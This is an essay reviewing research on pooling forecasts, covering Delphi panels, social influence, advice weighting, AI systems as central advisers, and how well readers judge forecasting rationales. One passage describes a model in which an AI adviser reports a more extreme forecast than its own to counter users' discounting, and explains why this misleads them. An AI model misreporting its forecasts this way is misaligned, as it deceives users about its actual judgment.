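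A larger majority didn't lead to better revisions either, as the number of other answers had no effect on how much participants' accuracy improved. Participants were least likely to change their answers in groups of ten, and more likely to in smaller and larger groups. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Since everyone saw rationales, we can't tell from the experiment how the same majority would have affected participants who saw only the answers.

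People seem able to cope with a fair amount of reading. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, used the same design to study workload. The median workload rating was 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer work in other studies, and it did not rise with group size. The one sign of strain was in groups of 19, where participants who read diverse arguments rated the task about 7 points more demanding than those who read one argument in many wordings. Participants answered only ten short questions, so experts on a long survey might tire sooner.

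### Whether other people's numbers harm a crowd

The best-known case against sharing numbers is an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and had them answer six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Participants saw no one else's answers on two questions, the average from the previous round on two others, and every individual estimate from all previous rounds on the remaining two. They earned money for answers close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with others.

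Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. Participants also became more confident. The true value was further from the centre of the group's answers than in the control condition. It scored about one point lower on a scale from 0 (outside the whole range) to 6 (right in the middle).

"Undermine" is still a strong word for these results, because the error of the combined estimate fell slightly. Aitchison and colleagues set out an identity showing that if a group's variance falls while its own error stays level, its members must have become more accurate on average. A participant who only wanted a better answer for personal use therefore gained from seeing the others' estimates. But the group's spread became a worse guide to how uncertain the answer was.

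The slight fall in group error may also have been partly luck. The average first estimate of the number of murders was 838, far above the true 198, because a few people guessed very high. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to such guesses and which Lorenz and colleagues used to score the groups, was 174. Because this typical answer was slightly too low, seeing the ordinary average happened to push participants in the right direction, even though that average was much too high.

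Gürçay and colleagues wondered whether people needed reasons as well as numbers. They gave 16 similar questions to University of Pennsylvania undergraduates, 92 to 96 in each of three conditions. In two conditions, groups of 8 to 10 saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, discussed them in an online chat for 90 seconds, and then answered again privately. The researchers paid people for their own accuracy in one of these conditions and for the group's accuracy in the other, but this made no consistent difference. In the third condition, people answered twice on their own.

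Second answers were significantly more accurate than first answers on 12 of the 16 questions in both chat conditions, but on none when people worked alone. For the height of the world's tallest building, the typical error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 after discussion with individual pay, and from 2,093 to 948 with group pay. Gürçay and colleagues also found a benefit from social influence when they applied their own tests to the data from Zurich. However, their main tests measure individual errors, so the combined estimate may have barely improved.

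The chat experiment had no condition with numbers alone, but some of its results suggest that seeing other people's estimates accounted for much of the improvement. Gürçay and colleagues modelled each second estimate as a weighted average of the person's first estimate and the group's median, with more confident people giving more weight to themselves. The model left out arguments, yet it predicted an improvement on 15 of the 16 questions. Independent raters also coded the chats line by line. Groups did better when their members offered more estimates or changed their minds, but messages with information that others might not know did not clearly predict accuracy. I wouldn't conclude that the information was useless, because the raters agreed only moderately, all the codes together explained about 3% of the variation, and people had only ninety seconds to make their arguments.

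### Who influences whom

Whether social influence helps a crowd depends partly on how it spreads. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network (where everyone has about the same number of contacts), a centralised network (where one person is visible to all the others) or a control group without social information. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

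Decentralised influence can improve the average because accurate people tend to move less. If everyone moved equally far towards everyone else, the changes would cancel out and the average would stay the same. If the people with the worst estimates move furthest, the average moves towards the truth, as in the five-person panel above. Gürçay and colleagues found that the most accurate member of each group moved less than the others on 12 of 16 questions, and the least accurate moved more on all 16. Part of that is arithmetic, since someone whose guess is far off has further to move. In a centralised network, the average moves towards the central person's estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

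Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, by Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, argues that dispersed influence is not always better. It reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks, including Lorenz's and Becker's data. Groups did better with dispersed influence when first estimates were roughly normally distributed, and with more centralised influence when a few estimates were enormous, as with the murder question.

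This happens because a few absurd guesses can ruin a simple average, while a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them. That exception probably matters less for probability forecasts. Nobody can forecast more than 100%, so no single answer can distort the average as much as a guess that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Platforms that use the median also have some protection against outliers already. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), an earlier modeling paper, reached a similar general conclusion, that the effect of influence depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

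### An AI system at the centre

Many people who consult the same AI system form a centralised network, but the source at the centre isn't a random member of the crowd and may be more accurate than most of it. Suppose people's forecasts typically miss by 20 points and the AI system's by 10, and a very large number of people each move 30% of the way to its forecast. The table shows typical errors before and after this shift.

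| How the errors are related | One person | Average of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| People's errors are unrelated to one another and to the AI's | 20 → 14.3 | 0 → 3.0 |
| People's errors correlate at 0.2 and are unrelated to the AI's | 20 → 14.3 | 8.9 → 6.9 |
| People's errors correlate at 0.2, and the crowd's error correlates at 0.8 with the AI's | 20 → 15.3 | 8.9 → 8.8 |

Individual forecasts improve a lot in every row. The crowd's forecast gets worse in the first row, because its own errors would have cancelled out and the AI's do not. It improves in the second row, because the AI supplies something that the crowd as a whole lacks. In the last row it barely improves. If people in that row moved 60% of the way instead of 30%, the typical individual error would fall further, to 11.6 points, but the crowd's error would rise to 9.1.

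These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what to measure. A platform that pools forecasts needs to measure how closely the AI's errors match those of its crowd, and how far users move their forecasts when they use the assistant. Comparing each user's accuracy with and without the assistant would miss the problem.

An AI system could also be central to a panel without making a forecast. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, points out that Delphi experts depend on the facilitator to pass on important information because they never meet. If an LLM summarises the rationales and leaves out an argument, the whole panel misses it. Bolger and colleagues (2023) suggest that a chatbot could also be one of the agents who forecast, receive feedback and revise. A chatbot that makes one forecast among fifteen would have much less influence than one that writes the summary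 everybody reads, unless the panellists know which forecast is the chatbot's and give it special weight.

### Small discussions between private estimates

Dividing a crowd into small groups can also limit central influence. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five, and finally revised their own answers privately. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers.

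Part of that gain may have come from groups discarding wild guesses, which would help less with probabilities. But the design also let people exchange reasons within a group while keeping the groups independent. If one group convinced itself of something false, the other groups could offset the mistake. That protection would weaken if every group consulted the same AI system before answering.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) applies a similar idea to expert forecasts, using a Delphi panel with discussion between two rounds of estimates. Experts study the question and each make a private first estimate. They then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss why the estimates differ, sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

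Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. Pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. The study compared first and second estimates, so some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look, which Rowe and Wright found helped even people who received no feedback. A similar test of an AI assistant would need a control group of users who revise their forecasts without seeing anything from the AI.

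## How people weigh an adviser's forecast

An AI system's effect on a crowd depends partly on how far each person moves towards its forecast. Psychologists measure this in judge–adviser experiments. A participant (the "judge") estimates an unknown quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The adviser usually provides only a number, so these experiments are mainly evidence about sharing forecasts without rationales.

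Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events. In the sample question, a judge guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that "advisor K" said 1830. Suppose the judge changes the answer to 1885. The judge has then moved 27% of the way to K's answer, a weight of advice of 0.27:

(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.27

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge copied it. The canal opened in 1869, so this judge missed by 16 years. Averaging the initial estimate and the advice would have given 1867.5, a miss of 1.5 years.

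The average weight in Yaniv's first study was also 0.27. Thirty students answered 15 questions with advice drawn at random from 50 earlier students' answers, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the judges, with an average error of 49.6 years compared with 56.1, yet 28 of the 30 judges gave the advice less than half the weight. Giving an adviser's estimate less weight than its accuracy deserves, and one's own more, is called egocentric discounting. Himmelstein (2022) puts the usual average weight in such experiments between 0.2 and 0.3.

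These students got most of the benefit of a peer's advice even though they discounted it. Seeing the advice reduced their average error by about 20%, to 44.8 years. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, but raising every weight by 0.17 to reach that average would have reduced errors by only another 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Why people discount advice

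Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can inspect their own reasons but not the adviser's. The judge who guessed 1905 may remember some fact about steamships that pointed to that date, but sees no reasons for K's answer of 1830. If confidence depends on the evidence people can call to mind, they will trust their own answer more. People who know more should therefore discount advice more. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

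If this explanation is right, an AI assistant could reduce discounting just by showing its reasons. Yaniv considered two other explanations. One is that people overrate their own abilities, but that doesn't readily explain why those who knew less gave advice more weight. The other is that people feel committed to answers they have already given. Yaniv thinks this is unlikely because the students typed their answers privately and nobody asked them to justify anything, though people can presumably feel committed to an answer nobody else has seen.

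Later evidence is less favourable to Yaniv's account. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared people revising their own estimates with people combining other people's estimates. Participants often ignored advice when revising but averaged when combining, even though both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy. Neither unequal access to reasons nor inflated beliefs about oneself adequately explained the extra weight people gave their own estimates. So people may still discount advice somewhat even when the adviser explains everything.

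Discounting advice may also protect people from being misled. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but that trusting too much can be very harmful in the world outside them. A comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar evolutionary argument and adds that argumentation is the remedy, since it works better than taking advice on trust alone.

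Rationales should have different effects depending on which explanation is right. If people discount advice because they lack the adviser's evidence, almost any plausible list of reasons should lead them to give it more weight. If they discount it because they are wary, only reasons that hold up when checked should do so, which would be much better for accuracy.

### Choosing one forecast instead of averaging

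Few people move 27% of the way toward the advice. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 20% were around a half, and 22% were 0.7 or higher. Soll and Larrick (2009) argued that people mainly either choose one of the two estimates or average them. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate in close to half of the cases and averaged in only about 20%. In the rest, they seem to have used some other weight.

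Soll and Larrick compared averaging two forecasters' estimates with choosing one of them, using a model with three inputs: how much the forecasters differ in accuracy, how likely the judge is to recognise who is better, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging is usually more accurate, but choosing does better when one forecaster is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell which. The advantage of choosing grows if the forecasters share a bias.

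The same average weight can therefore produce quite different individual errors. In the earlier example of many people consulting one AI system, everyone moved 30% of the way to its forecast, and the typical individual error fell from 20 points to 14.3 when the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs. If a random 30% of people had copied the AI and the rest had ignored it, the average weight would still have been 0.3, but the typical error would have fallen only to 17.6. In a very large crowd the average forecast is the same either way, so choosing one forecast instead of averaging the two raises the typical individual error without making the crowd any more independent of the AI.

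### The best weight on an adviser

How much weight an adviser deserves depends on both forecasters' accuracy and on how similar their errors are. Let the human's errors have standard deviation σH and the AI's σA, let ρ be the correlation between them, and assume that neither forecaster is biased. If the human gives the AI's forecast a weight of *w*, the variance of the error in the final forecast is:

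(1 − *w*)²σH² + *w*²σA² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσHσA

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to *w* and set the result to zero:

−2(1 − *w*)σH² + 2*w*σA² + 2(1 − 2*w*)ρσHσA = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the AI:

*w* = (σH² − ρσHσA) / (σH² + σA² − 2ρσHσA)

When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to Bednarik and Schultze's rule for independent forecasters, which weights each forecast in proportion to the other forecaster's error variance. The table applies the full formula to a human with typical errors of 20 points and an AI with typical errors of 15. The last three columns show the typical error of the final forecast under different weights.

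| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error if averaging | Error at a weight of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 17.8 |

If the person gives the AI only the weight that Yaniv's students gave one another, the person ends up less accurate than the AI alone in every row. Discounting a clearly better adviser therefore reduces accuracy much more than discounting a peer does. Averaging works fairly well when the person's and the AI's errors are not too similar, but once the correlation between them passes about 0.46, the person would do better to copy the AI.

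At a correlation of 0.75, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 1, and the human's forecast adds nothing. In general this happens when ρ equals σA/σH, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the human's. The human may still know something useful, but a weighted average can't make use of it. Above that correlation, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which means moving past the AI's forecast, away from the human's.

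People rarely know any of these inputs. Bednarik and Schultze calculated how much misjudging relative accuracy increases a person's error when the two forecasters' errors are independent. Under their formula, someone in the first row of the table who overestimates their own relative accuracy threefold (as a ratio of variances) would give the AI a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.64. Their typical error would be 13.7 points, which is worse than averaging but still far better than the 20 points they started with.

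The correlation may be even harder to judge. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, yet gain confidence when opinions that are not independent agree. A person and an AI system that have read the same articles will often agree, and the person may take this as confirmation. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, describe how even good advice can make overconfidence worse. They distinguish revising a best guess from revising the range of values one considers likely. In a forecast of a yes-or-no event, the probability itself expresses confidence, so overconfidence directly affects the Brier score.

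The formula gives the best fixed weight for someone who sees only the numbers, but when the adviser also gives reasons, the right weight varies from question to question. In the coalition example, the justified weight of advice was about 2.3, which would look like a mistake to anyone who saw only the numbers.

### What happens when the adviser gives reasons

Even without being given reasons, people can tell good advice from bad to some extent. In another of Yaniv's studies, a computer generated advice for 76 people by adding or subtracting up to 75 years from each first estimate, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Averaged across conditions, people gave helpful advice a weight of about 0.34 and unhelpful advice about 0.28. Yaniv suggests that people could recall more facts supporting the helpful numbers. For an adviser's reasons to improve accuracy, they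 should widen this small gap.

A larger average weight is not enough. Suppose a person's forecasts typically miss by 20 points, and that half of the advice they receive misses by 10 and the other half by 30, with all errors independent:

| Weight on good advice | Weight on poor advice | Typical final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 13.7 |

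If reasons make all advice more persuasive, the person gains slightly at first and then loses. The person gains much more if reasons make only the good advice more persuasive, even with less average weight on advice than in the third row. An experiment that reports only that explanations increased reliance on an adviser therefore can't show whether the explanations helped.

One experiment in McColl's doctoral thesis, *Some influences upon revisions of judgment* (2010), looked at numerical advice with and without reasons, and at whether people could tell good advice from poor. Others examined what happens when people know how the adviser produced the number. McColl concluded that people cannot easily distinguish potentially beneficial advice from poor advice, and that they have trouble assessing and using even objectively good advice.

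The Delphi finding that reasons led to fewer but better revisions is somewhat more encouraging, but it doesn't show how much weight panellists would have given the same good and bad forecasts without the reasons. The evidence from judge–adviser experiments is too limited to conclude that reasons reliably make people give advice more weight, or that they do so more for good advice than for bad.

### Human and machine advisers

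*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The findings are compatible, because people who have not seen an algorithm err may start with a favourable view of it.

People can quickly lose trust in human advisers too. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form opinions of an adviser rapidly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This is a particular problem for probability forecasts, because events to which a well-calibrated adviser gives an 80% chance will still fail to happen about one time in five. A user who counts each of these as an error will discount a good forecaster.

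In a 2023 study of forecasting, Himmelstein and Budescu reported that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play a "City Manager Game". Players forecast outcomes such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, received advice, and forecast again. The advice was a number fixed in advance and attributed to the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. No AI system produced the advice during the game, and the paper describes no reasons accompanying the numbers, so the study measures how people respond to a number and its stated source.

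Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the weights in two ways:

| Supposed source | Fitted weight, all rounds pooled | Weight averaged across people |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks first in one column and last in the other. The pooled figures come from fitting a single weight to all rounds, which gives much more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. If someone moves 10% of the way to advice that is 10 units away and 70% of the way to advice that is 100 units away, the average weight is 0.40 but the pooled weight is 0.69. The intervals around the pooled weights overlap heavily (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI, 0.36 to 0.70 for personal AI). Each source appeared in only two rounds, on different tasks and in the same order for everyone, so we can't conclude that people trusted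 one kind of adviser more than another.

The gap between the columns suggests that people gave distant advice more weight than nearby advice. Yaniv found the reverse among his more knowledgeable participants, whose weights fell from 0.33 for nearby advice to 0.17 for distant advice. Perhaps the players whose first forecasts were furthest off knew they were guessing. Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants gave even distant advice a weight of about 0.5.

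When both AI sources gave advice together, players gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI. But many people won't consult a second source if doing so takes effort. In rounds where players had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's number, they tried only 54% of the time. With a ten-character code and eight seconds, they tried 42% of the time and succeeded 20% of the time. Twenty of the 69 players didn't obtain the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code. People may also skip an assistant's rationale if seeing it takes an extra step, although opening a link is easier than typing a code under a time limit.

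Liu and Sinchaisri's model also shows how an adviser could exaggerate to compensate for discounting. Suppose an AI system's forecast is 80%, the user's is 50%, and the user will give the advice a weight of 0.6. An honest report of 80% would move the user to 68%, while a report of 100% would move them to 80%. But the reported number would no longer be the system's forecast, so a user who gave it more weight than expected would become overconfident, and one who compared it with the evidence would misjudge how strongly the system had weighed that evidence.

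The experiment tested a related adjustment that set the enterprise AI's number as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the other side, so an equal average of the two would have been exactly right. Players' average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference (−15.4 to 4.5) includes zero. The adjustment also required knowing the true answer, which real forecasters don't know when they make a forecast.

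### Estimating before or after the advice

People who see advice before making an estimate may lose track of what they would have thought on their own. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, had students estimate the dates of 100 historical events either before or after seeing another student's answer. Both groups then judged how likely it was that the true date fell within an interval around that answer. Students who had seen the answer first were more confident in it, even though both groups had the same information by then and the order should have made no difference.

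Koehler and Beauregard argue that the advice had shifted what these students regarded as their own independent estimates, so the adviser seemed to agree with them, and they took the agreement as support. In one experiment, participants gave their "own" estimate separately from a final one that could incorporate the advice, which helped distinguish this unnoticed influence from deliberate use of the advice.

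The effect can make people give advice much more weight than they intend. Suppose someone would have forecast 60% alone, but they see an AI system's forecast of 80% first, and this leads them to think of 70% as their own view. If they then average 70% and 80%, they arrive at 75% and believe they have given the AI's forecast half the weight. Its actual weight is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

Other experiments found that people sometimes move away from advice they see first. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw the advice first made fewer estimates close to it than people who formed their own estimate and then revised it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph. The advice was the median guess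 of an earlier group. People who saw the advice before the photograph had less confidence in it and tended to settle on a slightly higher or lower age.

This seems to contradict Koehler and Beauregard, who found that seeing advice first increased confidence in it. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. A median guess is close to what many people would say on their own, so those who estimate first often get genuine confirmation from it. A single student's guess at a historical date matches other people's independent guesses much less often, so there is more room for false confirmation among those who see it first. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only speculation.

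Rader and colleagues also tested accuracy, with 1,232 people. Some received poor advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the advice before estimating anchored on these extreme numbers, and when the advice was good, they lost accuracy by moving away from it. Those who estimated first were more accurate overall, although both orders were better than no advice. This is a fairly strong argument for estimating first when a user doesn't know how good an AI system is, but the evidence comes from guesses about ages, not forecasts.

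Having one's own estimate also has a drawback, because people tend to defend it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe how people who already hold an opinion fail to make full use of other people's. The loss grows with the number of advisers, since people give the others about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate and independent, the best total weight on the others rises from 2/3 with two advisers to 8/9 with eight. It would rise much less if the advisers were LLMs that make similar errors.

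People who have made an estimate may also reveal it when asking for advice. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) show that putting a number in the request, as in "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?", introduces shared errors and reduces the benefit of averaging. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that thinking independently first makes this mistake more likely, because people's own views are then fresh in their minds. A user who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a forecast before consulting the adviser, but leave it out of the question.

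## Whether readers can tell good rationales from bad

Rationales can make good advice more persuasive than bad advice only if some of their features correlate with accuracy and readers respond to those features more than to others. Researchers can test both conditions using forecasting tournaments, which record what people wrote and how their forecasts turned out.

### How accurate forecasters write

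Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues compared people of widely varying skill, from paid online workers to superforecasters, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar cases used to estimate a base rate.

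The researchers trained a classifier to detect comparison classes from words such as "average", "past" and "between". They also measured dialectical complexity, which is how far a writer grapples with considerations that point in different directions (more "howevers") rather than adding reasons for the same conclusion (more "moreovers"). The top forecasters used more comparison classes, scored higher on dialectical complexity and wrote more about the past. Training and teamwork shifted other people's rationales in the same direction.

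These are differences between people's average habits, but someone consulting an adviser usually has to judge a single rationale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Good Judgment Project to test whether a single rationale can be judged.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

The researchers defined sixty reasoning patterns in plain language and predicted whether each would be associated with accuracy, error or neither. They then took each person's first rationale of at least ten words on each yes-or-no question, 55,463 in all. An LLM, GPT-4o, read each rationale along with the question, the resolution rules, the date and the person's probability. It scored every pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence).

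The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely occurred and combined the rest into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the remaining fifth, so a rationale's score never depended on the outcome of its own question.

They measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with this measure and at 0.51 with the average accuracy over a season of people with at least ten usable rationales. For older methods of text analysis, including the comparison-class classifier, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Rescoring the rationales with a different LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 0.15 and 0.54.

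A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Much of the rest is luck. Averaging over many questions removes most of that luck, which is why the correlation for forecasters is much higher.

These are some of the patterns that had the same relationship with accuracy for single forecasts and for forecasters:

| Pattern | What the LLM looked for | Goes with |
|---|---|---|
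| Forecast and rationale align | The probability fits the outcome and the uncertainty described in the text | Accuracy |
| Timing | The writer takes account of how much time is left | Accuracy |
| Fact based | Most statements have details that someone could verify | Accuracy |
| Concrete reasoning | The writer explains how the event would come about in this situation | Accuracy |
| Extreme confidence | The writer states that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | Error |
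| Confirmation bias | The writer cites evidence for one outcome and doesn't look for evidence against it | Error |
| Simplification bias | The writer reduces a complex situation to a simple one | Error |
| Gut based | The writer relies on intuition without evidence | Error |
| FOG based | Most statements are vague generalities or emotive language | Error |

Causal explanations appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. Causal explanations had a slightly negative weight once the regression accounted for the other patterns, so they were not a sign of accuracy. Statistical reasoning had a weight close to zero. The "inside view" pattern, which means ignoring past cases altogether, was more informative, with one of the largest negative weights for forecasters.

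The weights are a poor guide to how to write rationales. For single forecasts, "extreme confidence" had the largest negative weight, while "inevitable or impossible", which has almost the same definition, had the second largest positive weight. When two predictors overlap that much, either weight means little on its own.

### Why weak rationales are easier to identify

Karvetski and colleagues divided the rationales into nine equal groups by score. Forecasts in the lowest group scored 0.13 worse than the crowd median, and those in the third lowest scored 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three. If the crowd forecast 20% and the event didn't happen, a forecast of 41% would score 0.13 worse than the crowd, and a forecast of 28% would score 0.04 worse.

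This asymmetry probably arises because bad reasoning can hurt a forecast more than good reasoning can improve it. People who reason well from evidence that everyone has will end up close to the crowd median, and they can beat it consistently only if they know or notice something others have missed. People who reason badly can end up almost anywhere. A rationale can show that its writer was guessing, but even an excellent one may come from someone who missed a decisive fact.

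The asymmetry limits how much the score can improve a crowd's forecast. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 with the best-scoring rationales. This barely improved the median, because weak forecasts have little effect on it. Choosing people whose rationales scored well on average across a season worked better.

### What readers reward

In the tournament's final season, forecasters on one platform rated the usefulness of rationales from another on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters had already made forecasts on the same questions, and they saw each rationale as a "tip" without its author's name or probability. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 each. To make the test fair, they took the LLM score's weights from the three earlier seasons.

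| Correlation with accuracy | Readers' average rating | LLM score |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (5,190) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Forecasters with at least ten rated rationales (141) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The difference for single forecasts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for forecasters could be due to chance (p = 0.097), although it was larger and clearer when the analysis included all 409 people with at least one rated rationale (0.26 against 0.42).

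The ratings of two people who had read the same tips correlated at only 0.33. Averaging 11 ratings removes most of that noise, so the averages from two separate sets of 11 readers should correlate at about 0.85. Readers as a group therefore had fairly consistent preferences, but these had little to do with accuracy. A single reader does worse than the group. By the same calculation, one person's rating would correlate with accuracy at about 0.04.

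Readers consistently preferred longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating, but at −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. In the full set of 55,463 rationales, the correlation between length and accuracy was within 0.01 of zero.

Forecasters who usually wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (0.24). The reason may simply be diligence, as with the number of comments in teams.

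Readers were mostly right to prefer facts and concrete reasoning and to mark down vagueness and guesswork, but they misjudged how much each feature mattered. When the researchers used the same features to predict both ratings and accuracy, length had the largest weight for ratings. "Extreme confidence" had the largest weight for accuracy, and that weight was negative. It had almost no weight for ratings, so readers seem not to have penalised it.

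### How far the comparison is fair

The gap between 0.07 and 0.23 probably exaggerates how poorly people judge rationales. GPT-4o saw the probability next to each rationale, but the human raters didn't. The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the rationale matched the probability, which the raters had no way to judge. Some of the LLM score's advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o's access to the probability rather than from a better assessment of the reasoning.

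The researchers had also fitted the LLM score's weights to accuracy itself, while the raters had a different task. The top of their scale meant "Extremely Useful" and great use of CHAMPS KNOW, the project's training checklist, which covers topics such as comparison classes and the norms of political institutions. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, long after the tournament, so its output may have reflected how some of the events turned out.

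A second dataset, from an experiment on team forecasting, addresses some of these problems. Its 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Participants forecast quantities and later rated how helpful other people's rationales were for updating their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the old tournament, without refitting, to 42,809 of these rationales.

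This time, readers did slightly better than the LLM score on single forecasts (a correlation of 0.19 against 0.16). They were also better at telling good rationales from the very best. The LLM score was still better at identifying accurate forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why readers improved, but asking readers what would help their own forecasts may have focused them on accuracy more than a training checklist did.

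People's judgments of rationales therefore contain some information, about as much as the LLM score does for a single forecast. But raters still preferred longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings and the square root of the word count. No reasoning pattern predicted the ratings as well as length did.

### Whether the best-rated tips helped most

After rating a tip, readers could revise their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues didn't analyse these revisions, but Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues already had, in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (2017). They studied 8,498 tips, of which 4,317 had led at least one reader to update. For each tip, they compared the average rating, the share of readers who updated, and how often those updates brought a forecast closer to the outcome.

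| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and share of readers who updated | 0.45 |
| Rating and improvement in accuracy | 0.01 |
| Share of readers who updated and improvement in accuracy | 0.06 |

Readers tended to act on the tips they rated highly, but those tips improved their forecasts no more than others did. A tip's length predicted its rating (0.59) and, less strongly, updates (0.24), but not improvement (0.02).

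The measure of improvement is crude. It records only whether each update made a forecast better or worse, and many tips had just one update, so luck would hide a modest relationship between ratings and improvement. Still, the wording of a tip contained some clues to how much it would help. A statistical model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on the wording predicted improvement with a correlation of 0.21 in a test on 500 tips with more than three updates each. Readers' ratings seem to have missed most of these clues.

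The tips that helped most used more adverbs and conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", which fits the finding that good forecasters weigh opposing considerations. They also used words like "no" and "unlikely" more often. This may not reflect better reasoning, since arguments against change will usually help if most of the events in question don't happen. Quotations, numbers and proper nouns were more typical of tips that persuaded readers than of tips that helped them.

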